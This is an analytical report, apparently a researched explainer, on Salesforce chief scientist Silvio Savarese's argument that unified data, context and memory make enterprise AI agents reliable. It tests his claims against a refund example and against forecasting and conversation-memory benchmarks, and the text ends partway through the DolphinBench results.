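# Silvio Savarese on data, context and memory as foundations for reliable AI agents

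## What does Savarese say a reliable business agent needs?

Silvio Savarese is an Italian computer scientist and the chief scientist of Salesforce, an American company that sells software for sales, customer service and marketing. He earned his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology in 2005, taught at the University of Michigan, and joined Stanford in 2013. He worked there on computer vision, robotic perception and machine learning, according to Stanford University's *Silvio Savarese, Associate Professor*. He has led AI research at Salesforce since April 2021, according to *Dr. Silvio Savarese*, a profile published by Sea, where he is a board member. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed him to its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts listed in the United Nations' *Panel Members*.

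Since 2025 Savarese has argued that companies can trust AI agents only if the agents behave consistently, which depends partly on how well a company has organised its data. He writes as both a scientist and an executive of Salesforce, which sells AI agents and the data platform they run on. Salesforce also published most of his writing on the subject.

### How an agent gets company information

An enterprise agent is an AI system that uses a language model and software tools to carry out tasks in a company's systems. In *Simulating lousy conversations*, a 2025 Stack Overflow interview, Savarese describes agents as "sophisticated frameworks built around" large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to generate text.

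Suppose a customer wants to return a pair of shoes. The agent's software sends the model the request and a list of tools, such as an order lookup and a refund function. The model produces a call to the order lookup. The software runs the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces another call or a reply. This repeats until the task is complete or a person takes over. Because the agent can issue refunds, it may refund the wrong order when it makes a mistake, rather than just give a wrong answer as a chatbot would.

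The model's general training doesn't cover this customer's order or, most likely, the shop's current returns policy. The model has to receive those details as context, the information available to it when it answers or acts. A large company's records are far bigger than the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once, so something has to select what goes in.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual way of choosing what to put in the context window. The software splits the company's documents into passages and uses an embedding model to turn each one into a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the software converts it to numbers too and looks for the closest passages, often by cosine similarity. If *q* is the question's list and *d* is a passage's list, the score is (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|), which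 approaches 1 as the lists get closer to pointing in the same direction. The best-scoring passages go into the context window with the question, and the model writes its answer from them.

*AI Models Are a Dime a Dozen* (2025), a Salesforce newsroom article, illustrates the difference with a customer service case. An unnamed company had a strong language model that could give only generic replies because it was not connected to the company's knowledge systems. RAG changed only the model's context, letting it draw on stock levels, customer history and current prices. The article gives no measurements.

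Flaws in the documents also carry over into RAG's results. Last year's returns policy and this year's have nearly the same meaning, so their embeddings lie close together and a search may return either. Metadata (data that describes other data) distinguishes the two policies, in this case by recording the date each took effect and the region it covers. Better embeddings can't supply those dates if nobody recorded them.

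### Why consistency matters as much as capability

Savarese set out his main argument in 2025 in Salesforce's *How Enterprise General Intelligence (EGI) Will Form a New Business Imperative*. Enterprise General Intelligence is his term for business AI that is highly capable and consistent. He presents it as a more practical goal than artificial general intelligence, a machine that would match or surpass people in every area.

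Savarese defines capability as working across several software systems, reasoning through business rules, carrying out complex research and operations, and adapting when conditions change. He defines consistency as reliable, predictable results, but also includes "seamless integration into existing systems" and adherence to governance rules. These are distinct requirements. An agent could give the same answer every time while breaking the company's approval policy, or follow every policy and still have no connection to the billing system. Because he counts integration as part of consistency, the link between good infrastructure and consistent agents is partly true by definition.

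Savarese attributes inconsistency to jagged intelligence, the tendency of a model to succeed at hard tasks and fail at easier ones. *In AI we trust?* (Savarese, 2025), a post that the news site GeekWire labels as sponsored, gives the example of a model that can beat a chess grandmaster but cannot finish a child's puzzle. *Introducing eVerse*, an announcement by Salesforce's AI research group, gives a smaller example. When asked where Christmas comes before Thanksgiving, a leading model correctly answered "in the dictionary". When asked where Thanksgiving comes before Christmas, it gave the same answer, although the correct one was the calendar.

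Savarese's argument that inconsistency leads to lost trust depends on the harm that errors do. In a follow-up article for Salesforce, he contrasts a poor restaurant suggestion, which a consumer will forgive, with a business agent's mistake, which can mean "missed revenue, broken processes, and damaged customer relationships". In his first EGI article, he adds that a financial analyst who uses current models to prepare a report on a company going public will have to check the work meticulously because of the jaggedness. Task difficulty doesn't predict where a jagged model will fail, so the analyst has to check every part, not only the hard ones, and this takes up much of the labour the model saved.

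This is the best-argued part of his case, though he sometimes overstates it. In the sponsored post, Savarese writes that in business "the tolerance for error disappears", but a few paragraphs later he says an agent recommending products can tolerate more error than one assessing loan applications. The later claim is more plausible, and more useful to a company deciding where to begin. He also cites a Stanford finding that 45% of workers do not trust the accuracy, capability or reliability of AI systems. The figure combines three complaints, so it doesn't show how much of the distrust comes from inconsistency.

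Savarese arranges the two qualities in what he calls the Capability-Consistency Matrix, with a sporting comparison for each cell.

| Cell | Capability | Consistency | Savarese's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | Low | Low | Early systems of limited business value; a weekend tennis enthusiast |
| Prodigy | High | Low | Impressive on complex tasks but unpredictable; a gifted, erratic soccer player |
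| Workhorse | Low | High | Some traditional software, good at a narrow range of simple tasks; a reliable team player in one position |
| Champion | High | High | The goal of EGI; an Olympic champion |

Savarese says a prodigy may do well enough in consumer products, but businesses need champions, and capability and consistency have to improve together. He expects companies to use many specialised agents, each a champion at its own job, instead of one system that does everything.

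The matrix has no scale on either axis, and an ordinary success rate isn't enough to place an agent in it. An agent that completes 60% of its tasks might complete the same 60 out of 100 on every run, so the company can learn which ones to give it. Or it might complete any given task only six times out of ten, so the company can't rely on it for any of them. Savarese cites success rates for generic agents of 58% on simple tasks and barely more than a third on complex ones, but these figures don't distinguish between the two cases.

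### The readiness framework

Savarese proposes an EGI Readiness Framework to help companies reach the champion cell. It covers infrastructure, risk governance and staff skills. For governance, companies sort uses by how serious an error would be, decide how confident a system must be before it acts alone, and set rules for passing exceptions to people. For skills, they train employees to work with the systems and to feed corrections back.

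Infrastructure is where data comes in. Savarese calls it the "piping" and holds that results depend on all of it, not just on the model. It has four components:

- **Memory and "brain" systems** store, retrieve and process information. His two examples are RAG and embeddings.
- **Interface systems** connect the AI to its users and to other software, through text, voice, images and video.
- **Action systems** turn decisions into operations, for instance through application programming interfaces (APIs), the channels by which one program sends requests to another.
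- **Data architecture** is the organised store of company data on which the rest draws. Here he names Data Cloud, a Salesforce product.

Savarese writes that memory systems let agents learn from past interactions, but his two examples, RAG and embeddings, are ways of searching a store. They keep nothing from a conversation unless other software saves it to the store. The follow-up article goes further and says RAG "acts as an agent's memory". In the stricter sense, agent memory is information kept from earlier interactions and made available in later ones. Providing it is a separate problem from search, and Salesforce's *Breaking the Memory Trilemma*, by Savarese's colleagues, treats it as one. A company could have excellent document search and still have an agent that asks a returning customer the same questions every week.

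### From data quality to trust

Savarese makes his central claim about data in the EGI article: "Organizations with well-structured, contextualized data repositories achieve stronger results with less complex systems." He does not explain why, but an example suggests a possible reason. If sales and support list the same customer under different spellings and addresses, an agent shipping a replacement has to search both systems, judge whether the records describe the same firm, and decide which address is current. If someone has already merged the records, the agent only has to look up one entry before placing the order.

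Merging data into one record beforehand leaves the agent fewer steps to get wrong. As an invented example, suppose each step goes right 95% of the time and errors are independent. Six steps in a row then all go right about 74% of the time (0.95⁶), and two steps about 90% (0.95²). A simple agent with tidy data could therefore outperform a more elaborate one with messy data. But someone has to do the merging, and any mistakes they make reach every agent that uses the record.

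Savarese asks companies for a shared taxonomy, lineage tracking and metadata standards, each of which could plausibly make agents more reliable. A shared taxonomy is a common set of categories. If sales counts anyone who has signed a contract as a customer, while support counts anyone with an open account, there are two answers to how many customers left last quarter, and an agent may give either depending on where it looks. Lineage tracking records where each piece of data came from and what changed it, so staff can trace a wrong price back to its source. Metadata standards make every system describe its data in the same way, so a rule such as "use only policies now in force" works across all of them.

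Savarese's own reasons are somewhat different. He wants taxonomies that "span both digital and physical domains" and metadata standards that support "hybrid operations", which seems to refer to a future in which software agents work alongside robots and other machines. He explicitly connects only lineage to trust, in a phrase about maintaining "provenance and trustworthiness". He adds that the work will immediately benefit ordinary analytics, which is probably true and is a good reason to do it regardless of what happens with agents.

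Savarese's argument is uneven. He supports the link from inconsistency to lost trust with costs and cases. He argues briefly but reasonably that retrieval makes answers more accurate, since a model cannot report an order it has no access to. But he only asserts that well-organised data makes agents more consistent, and the next sentence of the EGI article promotes Data Cloud. The article contains no comparison between companies with good and bad data, no measurement and no named customer.

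An agent can fail because its information is missing or contradictory, or because the model handles good information erratically. Data architecture deals directly with the first problem but helps with the second only indirectly, by leaving the model fewer steps to get wrong. The Thanksgiving riddle is an example of the second problem. Everything needed to answer it is in the question and in common knowledge, so a perfect customer database would not prevent the mistake.

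Others at Salesforce link data to reliability more firmly than Savarese does. An unsigned post from the research group (Salesforce, 2025) puts unified data "at the heart of" reliable agent performance and lists duplicate customer records, incomplete fields and inconsistent naming as obstacles, but it does not measure how often they cause problems. At a 2025 press conference covered by VentureBeat, Itai Asseo, a senior director in the group, said that retrieval combined with the company's reasoning engine had given customers twice the accuracy they got from major competitors. Even if that figure is right, it does not show how much of the gain came from the data and how much from the reasoning engine.

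### What Savarese has said since

His later statements still emphasise consistency, but they treat data differently. In Computer Weekly's *Salesforce shifts focus from AI models to agentic AI*, an agent has four parts: memory, a reasoning "brain", the user interface and function calling (the ability to operate other software). The EGI article counted memory and the brain as one component and also listed data architecture, which is no longer on the list. The remaining data work, building embeddings for better retrieval and organising information, is now part of memory. This is a narrower job than the one he gave companies earlier, since a vendor can supply embeddings but cannot decide on its own what a customer's sales and support departments should both mean by "customer".

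In the same interview, Savarese says the value of AI lies in the agent rather than the model, and that "the whole company is moving away from being obsessed with models". His evidence concerns training as much as data. Salesforce builds what it calls large action models, which are trained partly on feedback about how a software environment responds to each action. He says this makes their function calls much more accurate than those of ordinary language models. He also told Computer Weekly that small models can match large ones "as long as the use case is well specified". This ties good results from simpler systems to a narrow, clearly defined task, whereas the EGI article tied them to well-structured data. Both could be true, but he does not say which matters more, though a company with a limited budget would want to know.

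In the sponsored post of July 2025, Savarese combines the two approaches. He says that Data Cloud grounds Salesforce's agents in business-specific context, then devotes most of the post to a cycle of generating synthetic test data, measuring agents against it and training them on the results. Salesforce also sponsored a podcast episode from the media company Every, which interviewed him at Dreamforce 2025, Salesforce's annual conference. Its show notes cover both a unified platform that connects data to agents and the use of simulation to get consistent results. The eVerse announcement, which presents the cycle of testing and training as a product of the research group, credits simulation and training with moving agents from the prodigy cell to the champion cell, without citing data organisation.

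The readiness framework does not deal with knowledge that nobody has written down, which no taxonomy or lineage record can organise. Savarese told Stack Overflow that answering a patient's billing question at UCSF Health, a hospital system in San Francisco, means consulting many systems, and that the knowledge of how to find the answer is often "trapped in people's heads". In a pilot there, the agent calls in a human expert when it has no answer, and the system keeps the correction for later cases. Savarese reports that this raised the share of calls the AI can handle from 60–70% to 84–88%. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the lower figure is an industry estimate of how many calls are routine, not a measurement of the same agent before the teaching began.

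Savarese's most detailed statement about data is in Salesforce's *Operational Intelligence*, where he describes Engineering360, a platform for managing the company's 15,000 engineers. The platform combined code repositories, incident logs, deployment records and productivity figures from dozens of separate systems, integrating 90 billion records in real time. "We had, at last, a single source of truth," he writes, but the most important questions still took days to answer.

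Savarese says the missing piece was a layer that could reason over the records. His group built two systems to provide it. Deep Insights analyzes tables of business data to find trends and trace their causes, and Moirai, a family of models trained on numerical data, forecasts how measurements will change. Savarese maintains that a model trained on text alone cannot do this work, but he reports no test comparing one with his own systems and doesn't say how long the questions now take to answer.

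The story does not fit well with the claim that good data allows simpler systems. Salesforce had unified its data about as thoroughly as any company could, and it still needed two more specialised AI systems before the data was of much use for the hardest questions. Unified records may well have been necessary for those systems to work, but by Savarese's own account they were not enough.

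## How would unified data and metadata help an agent act correctly?

A refund request can illustrate most of what well-organised data can do for an agent. In this invented example, a customer named Maria Keller writes to an online shop on 4 April asking for a refund on a coffee grinder. The shop gives refunds up to 30 days after delivery. Its agent can search three systems, each of which holds part of her history.

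| System | Keller's ID | "Date" | Other contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | C-1042 | 1 March, when she ordered | One grinder, $120 |
| Billing | 88310 | 12 March, the latest transaction | $120 charged, $40 repaid for a missing part |
| Support | S-77 | 9 March, when the grinder arrived | Refund request for a $120 grinder |

The correct refund is $80. An agent that finds only the sales record counts 34 days and refuses a refund. If it finds only the support record, it counts 26 days and pays the full $120. Both answers are wrong, even though every record is accurate and the model reasoned sensibly from what it had. Keller might also get a different answer tomorrow if the agent searches another system first.

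**Identity matching** software links the three IDs by comparing names, addresses and phone numbers, then joining records that meet the company's rules for a match. The agent then finds the $40 and deducts it. If the rules are too strict, Keller's billing record may stay separate because she paid under a married name, and the shop overpays. If they are too loose, the software may merge her records with those of a relative at the same address, and the agent deducts money that went to someone else.

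**Field definitions** state what "date" means in each system, so the agent can choose the delivery date, which the policy uses. Once someone has marked which field holds that date, the shop can also count the days with a line of ordinary code instead of the model, and get the same result every time. This is probably the best argument for Savarese's claim that good data lets companies use simpler systems.

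**Lineage** helps the agent judge whether to trust the date. Suppose the support system normally copies it from the carrier's doorstep scan, but fills in the expected delivery date when there is no scan. If 9 March came from a scan, the agent can go ahead. If it was an estimate, the grinder may have arrived on 4 March, which would make Keller a day late, so the agent should check with the carrier first.

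**Access rules** set what the agent may read and do. The shop might let it read past refunds but not card numbers, and require approval for payouts over $50. The agent would then prepare Keller's $80 refund and wait for an employee to approve it. These rules mostly limit the damage from a wrong decision, and badly written ones can cause errors. For example, an agent without access to billing would never find the $40.

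Salesforce announced Agent Identity, a product for setting these limits, on 3 December 2026. *Salesforce gives AI agents identities of their own and a collective memory* (Dotson, 2026) quotes the company's chief marketing officer, Desiree Motamedi, on how she might use it. Her agent could read account details and draft an email, but could not send the email until she had reviewed it.

### What Data 360, Informatica and MuleSoft do

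Salesforce divides this work among three products, which its *Giving AI a Memory* describes as one system. Data 360, called Data Cloud until October 2025, joins customer records into "golden records", so Keller would have a single record covering all three of her IDs. A feature called Zero Copy also lets agents use data where it is already stored, so the company doesn't pay to store it twice.

Informatica contributes most of the metadata. Its master data management creates the equivalent of a customer's golden record for products, suppliers and equipment. For instance, it establishes that "Part A" in the warehouse is the item listed as "SKU-123" in the catalogue. Informatica's data catalogue lists the data a company holds, including data in older on-premises systems. The data catalogue would be a natural place to record the different meanings of "date". Informatica also supplies the lineage.

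MuleSoft connects Data 360 to other software. In the refund example, it could fetch the carrier's scan and pass the approved payment to the billing system.

*Giving AI a Memory* calls Data 360 "the memory", by which it means joined business records. Motamedi explained to Dotson that Salesforce has a separate product, Agent Memory, for information that comes up in conversations.

Salesforce (2025) announced on 27 May that it would buy Informatica for about $8 billion, not counting the stake it already held. The purchase closed on 18 November 2025, and Salesforce valued what it paid at about $9.6 billion in its annual report, nearly all of it in cash. "You have to get your data right to get your AI right," chief executive Marc Benioff said in the closing announcement from Salesforce (2025).

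### The "context is king" message

Benioff had made context the theme of his Dreamforce keynote a month earlier. Constellation Research's *Salesforce CEO Benioff* reports that he used the word repeatedly and argued that a language model alone is not enough. Three other executives develop the message in a Salesforce article. Their argument resembles Savarese's about data, but the wording and emphasis are their own.

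Rahul Auradkar, president of data foundations, defines context as what connects scattered data to a specific action. Without it, he says, data is "simple text floating around". Muralidhar Krishnaprasad, president and chief technology officer of engineering, describes a customer who calls a contact centre and doesn't have to repeat the problem to each representative. Shibani Ahuja, a senior vice president of marketing, says a model needs "a body", meaning a platform through which it can act.

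The article defines its terms loosely, comparing context to an AI system's working memory and, a few paragraphs later, to its long-term memory. The two require different engineering because working memory is roughly the text the model is currently processing, while long-term memory has to last after the conversation ends. An agent would need both to help Krishnaprasad's caller, since joined records would give it her orders but not necessarily what she told the last representative.

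*Giving AI a Memory* makes the stronger claim that a "context gap" is one of the top reasons "why more than 80% of AI projects fail". Salesforce gives no source for the figure, doesn't define failure, and doesn't estimate how many failures were due to missing context, so the figure shouldn't be treated as evidence.

The same article has more useful evidence from a named customer that had the "date" problem. Scott Strickland, chief commercial officer of Wyndham Hotels & Resorts, says inconsistent definitions across systems used to slow decisions and limit what AI could automate. He credits the Salesforce products with helping Wyndham move faster, but gives no measurements.

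### Questions that joined records cannot answer

Keller's refund depends on a few records. Once someone has joined and defined them, the answer takes a lookup and a subtraction. But suppose the shop's manager asks why refunds rose by a fifth in March. No record contains the reason, so someone has to compare thousands of refunds by product, warehouse and carrier, find what changed, and rule out coincidences.

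Questions of this kind came up with Engineering360, and they still took days to answer after Salesforce had unified its engineering records. Savarese's view that good data allows simpler systems could hold for routine lookups and fail for analysis, which would make it easier to reconcile with his account of the platform. He doesn't draw this distinction himself.

In Salesforce's *Operational Intelligence*, he blames the delay on dashboards, which display figures but leave people to interpret them. A single contact centre, he writes, can produce more data in an hour than a team can meaningfully review in a week. He uses "operational intelligence" to mean software that watches the data continuously, alerts people only to important changes, and lets them ask about those changes in plain language.

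Deep Insights does this for tables and also recommends an action. If asked about the March refunds, it might find that nearly all the extra ones came from one batch of grinders. Savarese says it automates work that once took an expert a week, but he names no test of whether it finds the right causes. Such a test matters because a table can show that two things rose together without showing which caused the other.

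Moirai handles time series, which are measurements of the same thing at successive moments, such as calls per hour. Salesforce trained it much as developers train language models, but on sequences of numbers. Savarese argues that training on text doesn't teach a model to treat numbers as amounts or to recognize how a series of them changes over time. His argument has some merit, because a language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, which doesn't directly reward it for being nearly right about a number.

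Salesforce already uses Moirai in its contact centre product to forecast demand and staffing needs. Salesforce's *Mastering Time Series Forecasting with Moirai* (2026) reports, based on customer feedback, that accuracy improved by 14% for understaffing and nearly 40% for overstaffing during the holiday period. The company doesn't say how many customers this covers or what they used before. *Forecasting Without the Data Science Team* (Wadhwa, 2026) describes a forecasting feature in Data 360 that also runs on Moirai 2.0, so the data platform now includes part of what Savarese found missing from unified data.

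### How much context improves a forecast

Savarese says Moirai's advantage over a conventional model is that it combines past figures with business context, such as a planned product launch or a holiday weekend. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark he co-authored, measures how well AI systems do this using 10,000 forecasting problems from 20 datasets. It gave language models each problem twice, once with only the past figures and once with a description of what was about to happen.

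The descriptions, called structured effects, have two levels. Macro effects describe the whole forecast period, including its overall trend, repeating cycle, and highest and lowest values. Micro effects describe parts of the period, and each has a start point, an end point and a measure of size. They include temporary spikes or dips, lasting shifts to a new level, and changes in a repeating pattern.

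The researchers scored each forecast by its mean absolute scaled error (MASE). For a forecast *ŷ* of actual values *y*, with past values *x* that repeat every *m* steps, this is:

MASE = average of |*ŷ* − *y*| ÷ average of |*x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋ₘ|

The denominator is the error from assuming that each value in the past data would equal the one from a season earlier. The researchers then divided each system's results by those of the same method on the forecast period. A final score of 1 means a system did no better than repeating last season's values, and lower is better.

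| System | Past figures only | With structured effects |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3, the best time-series model | 0.780 | Not tested |
| Moirai-2 | 0.782 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.953 | 0.565 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.109 | 0.781 |
| MoiraiAgent | 0.782 | 0.497 |

Both language models did worse than all four time-series models in the test when given only past figures, and Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than repeating last season's figures. This supports Savarese's case for specialised models, but his claim that a model trained on text can't do this work is too strong. Adding the structured effects cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error by 40.7%, to well below that of any time-series model without them.

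The winning system, MoiraiAgent, also relies on a language model. It uses GPT-5.6 Sol to interpret the effects, calls Moirai-2 for a first forecast, and then edits that forecast by running code. In the test, Moirai-2 received only numbers. The ability to use context that Savarese attributes to Moirai came from combining Moirai-2 with a language model, the kind of model he says is not enough.

In the company's post on the benchmark, *Introducing GIFT-Eval-CTX*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) emphasise that MoiraiAgent's error was 36.3% lower than that of the best model using history alone. That comparison combines the benefit of the agent with the benefit of being told about the future. MoiraiAgent's error was about 12% lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the same information. Some of that gap arose because GPT-5.6 Sol produced the requested number of values only about 40% of the time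 on medium and long forecasts, and the researchers had to trim or pad the rest. MoiraiAgent avoided the problem by starting from a forecast of the right length.

The more serious limit on these results is where the context came from. AI agents wrote the structured effects after seeing what happened, and code and another agent checked their work. A shop planning a sale knows the date, but not that orders will peak at 140% of their previous high on the third day, which is the sort of detail the benchmark included. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, saying they meant to test whether a system can use correct information, not whether it can find it. They also kept only problems that leading time-series models had forecast badly, where context had the most room to help. For both reasons, a company shouldn't expect its own forecasting errors to fall by 40%.

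The benefit of added information depended on what it described. Information about lasting shifts in level cut errors by about two-thirds, and information about temporary spikes and dips cut them by about 30%. Information about changes in a repeating pattern cut errors by only 6–9%, and it made GPT-5.6 Sol's long forecasts slightly worse. A general description of the period did not improve MoiraiAgent's medium or long forecasts unless it came with the specific events.

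Correct context didn't guarantee correct use either. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.8 the highest and lowest future values, its forecast matched that range in only 60% of cases. MoiraiAgent, which could check its numbers with code, matched it in more than 99.9%. This is a reason to let code count the days in the refund example.

### Salesforce's interest in the argument

Salesforce sells the solution to the problem it describes. Informatica brought in $470 million, or about 4%, of the company's $11.6 billion revenue in the quarter to 31 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). In the quarter to January 2026, annual recurring revenue from Data 360 and Agentforce, the company's agent platform, had passed $2.9 billion. Verdict reports that $1.1 billion of this came from Informatica's cloud business.

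Keller's three dates would mislead an agent from any vendor, so Salesforce's commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong. But it is a reason to ask what the company hasn't published. Salesforce has little incentive to report on a customer that saw no improvement after cleaning up its data, or on one that did just as well with a page of written definitions as with a data catalogue. Savarese's admission that unified data left important questions unanswered is more credible because it weakens the pitch for a data platform, although the same article then promotes two other Salesforce technologies.

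The weakest step in the argument is from "agents need well-defined data" to "companies need these products". Auradkar makes it when he says a company needs Data 360, then Informatica's catalogue, with MuleSoft to connect everything. A shop with three systems could write down what its date fields mean in an afternoon, but a bank with thousands of systems couldn't, and might well need to buy software.

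Buying a system to unify data and metadata has drawbacks besides its price. In SiliconANGLE's *Salesforce's next era* (2025), analysts otherwise enthusiastic about Salesforce's strategy list lock-in and operational complexity among the risks customers will focus on. Lock-in is a particular concern with metadata because a customer that changes vendors may have to rebuild years of definitions, matching rules and permissions.

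In the Salesforce article on context, Ahuja advises companies to start with "the biggest, most boring, Level 1 use case" and ask what minimum data they need to harmonise and clean for it. She also says that companies can't tear out and rebuild the architecture for agents later, though they can with simpler generative AI, so even a small first project may commit them to a platform for a long time.

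To handle refunds, an agent needs only the delivery date and the source of that date, the amount already repaid, the current refund policy, the limit above which an employee must approve, and a reliable link between each customer's IDs. The shop can leave its supplier records and marketing lists untidy until an agent needs them.

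## How should an agent remember past conversations?

Joined records don't include what Maria Keller types into the shop's chat window. Suppose she mentions in February that she is moving to Denver at the end of March, then in April asks the agent to send a replacement grinder "to my place". The sales system still lists her old address in Chicago. A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so the agent can get this right only if other software saved her remark in February and puts it in the context window in April.

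### Three methods

The simplest method is to save every conversation and put the full history in the context window each time Keller writes, so nobody has to decide what is worth keeping. With each new message, the model rereads the remark about Denver along with everything else she has ever told the agent.

Mem0, a memory system from a company of the same name, stores short facts instead. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes two steps that follow each exchange between user and agent. First, a language model receives the new exchange, the previous ten messages and a running summary of the conversation, and lists facts worth keeping, such as "Keller is moving to Denver at the end of March". Second, the software uses embeddings to find the ten stored memories most similar to each new fact, and the model then adds the fact, updates an existing memory, deletes a memory the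 fact contradicts, or changes nothing. When Keller writes again, the software searches the stored facts and gives the model only the closest matches.

Salesforce's researchers propose a third method, block-based extraction, which divides the saved conversations into blocks of ten. When a question arrives, a model reads each block separately and notes anything relevant. The blocks can be processed in parallel. A final model call combines the notes into an answer. For 300 conversations, this takes 30 calls for extraction and one for the answer.

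Mem0 selects what to keep before Keller asks a question. Block-based extraction selects it after the question, so it can find a remark that seemed trivial at the time, but a model has to reread the whole history for every question.

### The memory trilemma

Salesforce calls the choice between such methods a "memory trilemma", in which a company can have only two of accuracy, low cost and speed. In its example, an employee gets 10 replies a day from an agent that has 300 past conversations to read. At $0.08 a reply, that comes to $24 over 30 days.

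The $0.08 comes from *ConvoMem Benchmark* by Pakhomov, Nijkamp and Xiong (2025), three researchers in Savarese's organisation. Savarese is not an author. The cost varies widely with the model and the test. Reading 300 conversations cost less than $0.02 a reply with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-priced Google model, and nearly $0.07 with the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a harder test, Pro cost $0.52 a reply. Serving the same employee could therefore cost from about $6 to $156 a month.

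Discounts for repeated text may explain part of this spread. Text that a model has recently processed is cheaper to reuse, and the researchers asked many questions about the same histories. The shop wouldn't get that discount for a customer who writes once a month.

Salesforce's calculation also leaves out growth in the number of past conversations. If each of the 10 daily replies came in a separate conversation, the employee would add another 300 conversations every month, and the cost per reply would roughly double by the end of the next month.

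### What the ConvoMem study found

Pakhomov and colleagues tested memory with 75,336 question-and-answer pairs, using histories of up to 300 conversations. Language models wrote the conversations, each 80 to 120 messages long, for invented office workers such as financial analysts and IT administrators. The questions fall into six categories:

- **User facts:** what the user said, such as which university a daughter will attend.
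- **Assistant facts:** what the agent said, such as which software it recommended.
- **Changing facts:** the latest version of something the user has corrected, such as a meeting time.
- **Preferences:** advice that should fit the user's tastes or way of working.
- **Implicit connections:** advice that should take account of something the user hasn't mentioned again, such as a broken ankle.
- **Abstention:** whether the agent admits that the history doesn't contain the answer.

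The researchers kept a question only if small models could answer it reliably from the relevant conversations and could not answer it without them. Fewer than 5% of the generated examples passed all the checks. A wrong answer therefore probably comes from a failure of memory rather than a badly written question, but the benchmark leaves out the vague and half-finished remarks that real customers make.

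The table compares full history with Mem0. Where a figure changes, it does so as the history grows to 300 conversations.

| Measure | Full history | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on user facts | 95%, falling to 84% | 77.5%, falling to 61% |
| Accuracy on preferences | 77–90% | 30–45% |
| Accuracy on implicit connections | 63–82% | 25–45% |
| Cost per reply | $0.001, rising to $0.09 | $0.0007–0.0015 |
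| Delay | 1–2 seconds, rising to 23 | 3–7 seconds |

Full history also did well on changing facts, starting at 96–98% and falling to 85–92%.

Mem0's trouble with implicit connections probably comes from how it searches. When someone with a broken ankle asks how to relax this weekend, the question has little in common with a sentence about slipping on ice, so the two embeddings may not be close. With full history, the injury is already in the model's context.

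Mem0 did even worse when an answer depended on several messages. At 300 conversations, its accuracy on user facts was 61% when the answer depended on one message, 38% with three and 25% with six. With the full history, accuracy stayed at 83–84%. In one of the study's examples, the system must work out how many shares a user owns after two purchases and a sale, and it gets the total wrong if it misses any of the three.

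A mid-priced model was usually good enough. On implicit connections at 300 conversations, Flash scored 63.5% and Pro 65.8%, while the cheapest model, Flash Lite, scored 39.8%. This partly supports Savarese's view that small models can match large ones on a well-specified task, though there is a limit to how small they can be.

Salesforce's blog post makes retrieval look worse than the detailed results do. It says that retrieval systems in general are 30–45% accurate. The study's abstract gives the same range for Mem0, but that range fits Mem0's results on preferences, not on simple facts, where it started at 77.5%. The post also applies the range to Zep, a rival memory system that the researchers didn't test. Zep scored 66% in tests run by the company behind Mem0.

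### Does block-based extraction escape the trilemma?

The post presents block-based extraction as the solution, with 70–75% accuracy at close to the cost of retrieval. The study only partly supports this. On implicit connections that depended on one message, the method scored 70.8% at 300 conversations, against 63.5% for full history. When the connections depended on two messages, it scored 57.7%, against 65.5% for full history. On user facts that depended on two messages, it scored 64.2%, better than Mem0's 54.4% but well below the 75–83% that full history achieved on user facts.

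A likely reason is that the model processes each block separately. If Keller says in one conversation that her sister is allergic to nickel and in another that the grinder is a present for her sister, neither remark on its own seems relevant to a question about replacement parts. It takes both to show that the burrs matter.

The most accurate version is more expensive because it used Flash to read every block of the history. Using Flash Lite instead cut the price per token, the unit of text by which providers charge, about tenfold, but accuracy fell to 63.4%, the same as with the full history. The claim that the method could be 30 times faster is a calculation that assumes enough computers to read every block at once.

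The post's claim that block-based extraction reduced 27,000 tokens to 2,000 at 300 conversations cannot be right as stated, because the average conversation would then be only 90 tokens long, or about one token per message. In the study, extraction did shrink the text used for the final answer by 10 to 13 times, which leaves more room for the refund policy and order records that have to fit in the same context window.

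Pakhomov and colleagues suggest giving the agent the full history for roughly the first 30 conversations, and say this remains workable up to about 150, at a rising cost. They recommend considering block-based extraction between about 150 and 300 conversations, and retrieval after that. A shop's customer chats may be a tenth as long as the conversations in the study, so the amount of text is a better guide than the number of conversations.

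### Where Savarese's description of RAG fits

Savarese describes RAG as an agent's memory, but according to the subtitle of his colleagues' paper, the first 150 conversations don't need it. The two claims are easier to reconcile when documents and conversations are considered separately. A large company's documents overflow the context window from the first day, whereas a new user's conversation history starts at zero. The researchers estimate that an hour of conversation a day for four weeks produces only about 100,000 tokens, a tenth of what the largest context windows in their study could hold.

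An agent could sensibly use both methods at once, searching for the returns policy and reading all of Keller's chats. The method Savarese describes works for the policy, but for the chats it is less accurate than reading them all, at least while there are few.

### Does the ranking still hold?

The Mem0 company's own tests also found full history more accurate than its memory software, though by a smaller margin than in ConvoMem. Because the company sells that software, it has no obvious reason to exaggerate full history's accuracy. Chhikara and colleagues tested both approaches on ten long conversations of about 26,000 tokens each. Full history scored 72.9% with a typical delay of 9.87 seconds, while Mem0 scored 66.9% with a typical delay of 0.71 seconds.

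*DolphinBench* (Rathi, Yadav and Singh, 2026), a newer benchmark, tests whether agents use memories without being asked to. It has 600 tasks that depend on several years of simulated messages from three office workers. In one task, a chief executive asks for a latte without naming a café, and the agent has to order it from Blue Bottle because the executive once mentioned going there when out early. The researchers checked that an agent could complete each task with the relevant messages and would fail without them.

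They tried several memory products with two agent programs, Hermes and Claude Code. The table gives the share of tasks each combination completed.

| Memory system | Hermes with GPT-5.6-Luna | Hermes with MiniMax M3 | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent program's own | 65.7% | 26.5% | 26.3% |
| Mem0 | 70.7% | 47.8% | 32.3% |
| Honcho | 68.5% | 47.3% | 35.8% |
| Hindsight | 69.5% | 41.0% | Not reported |
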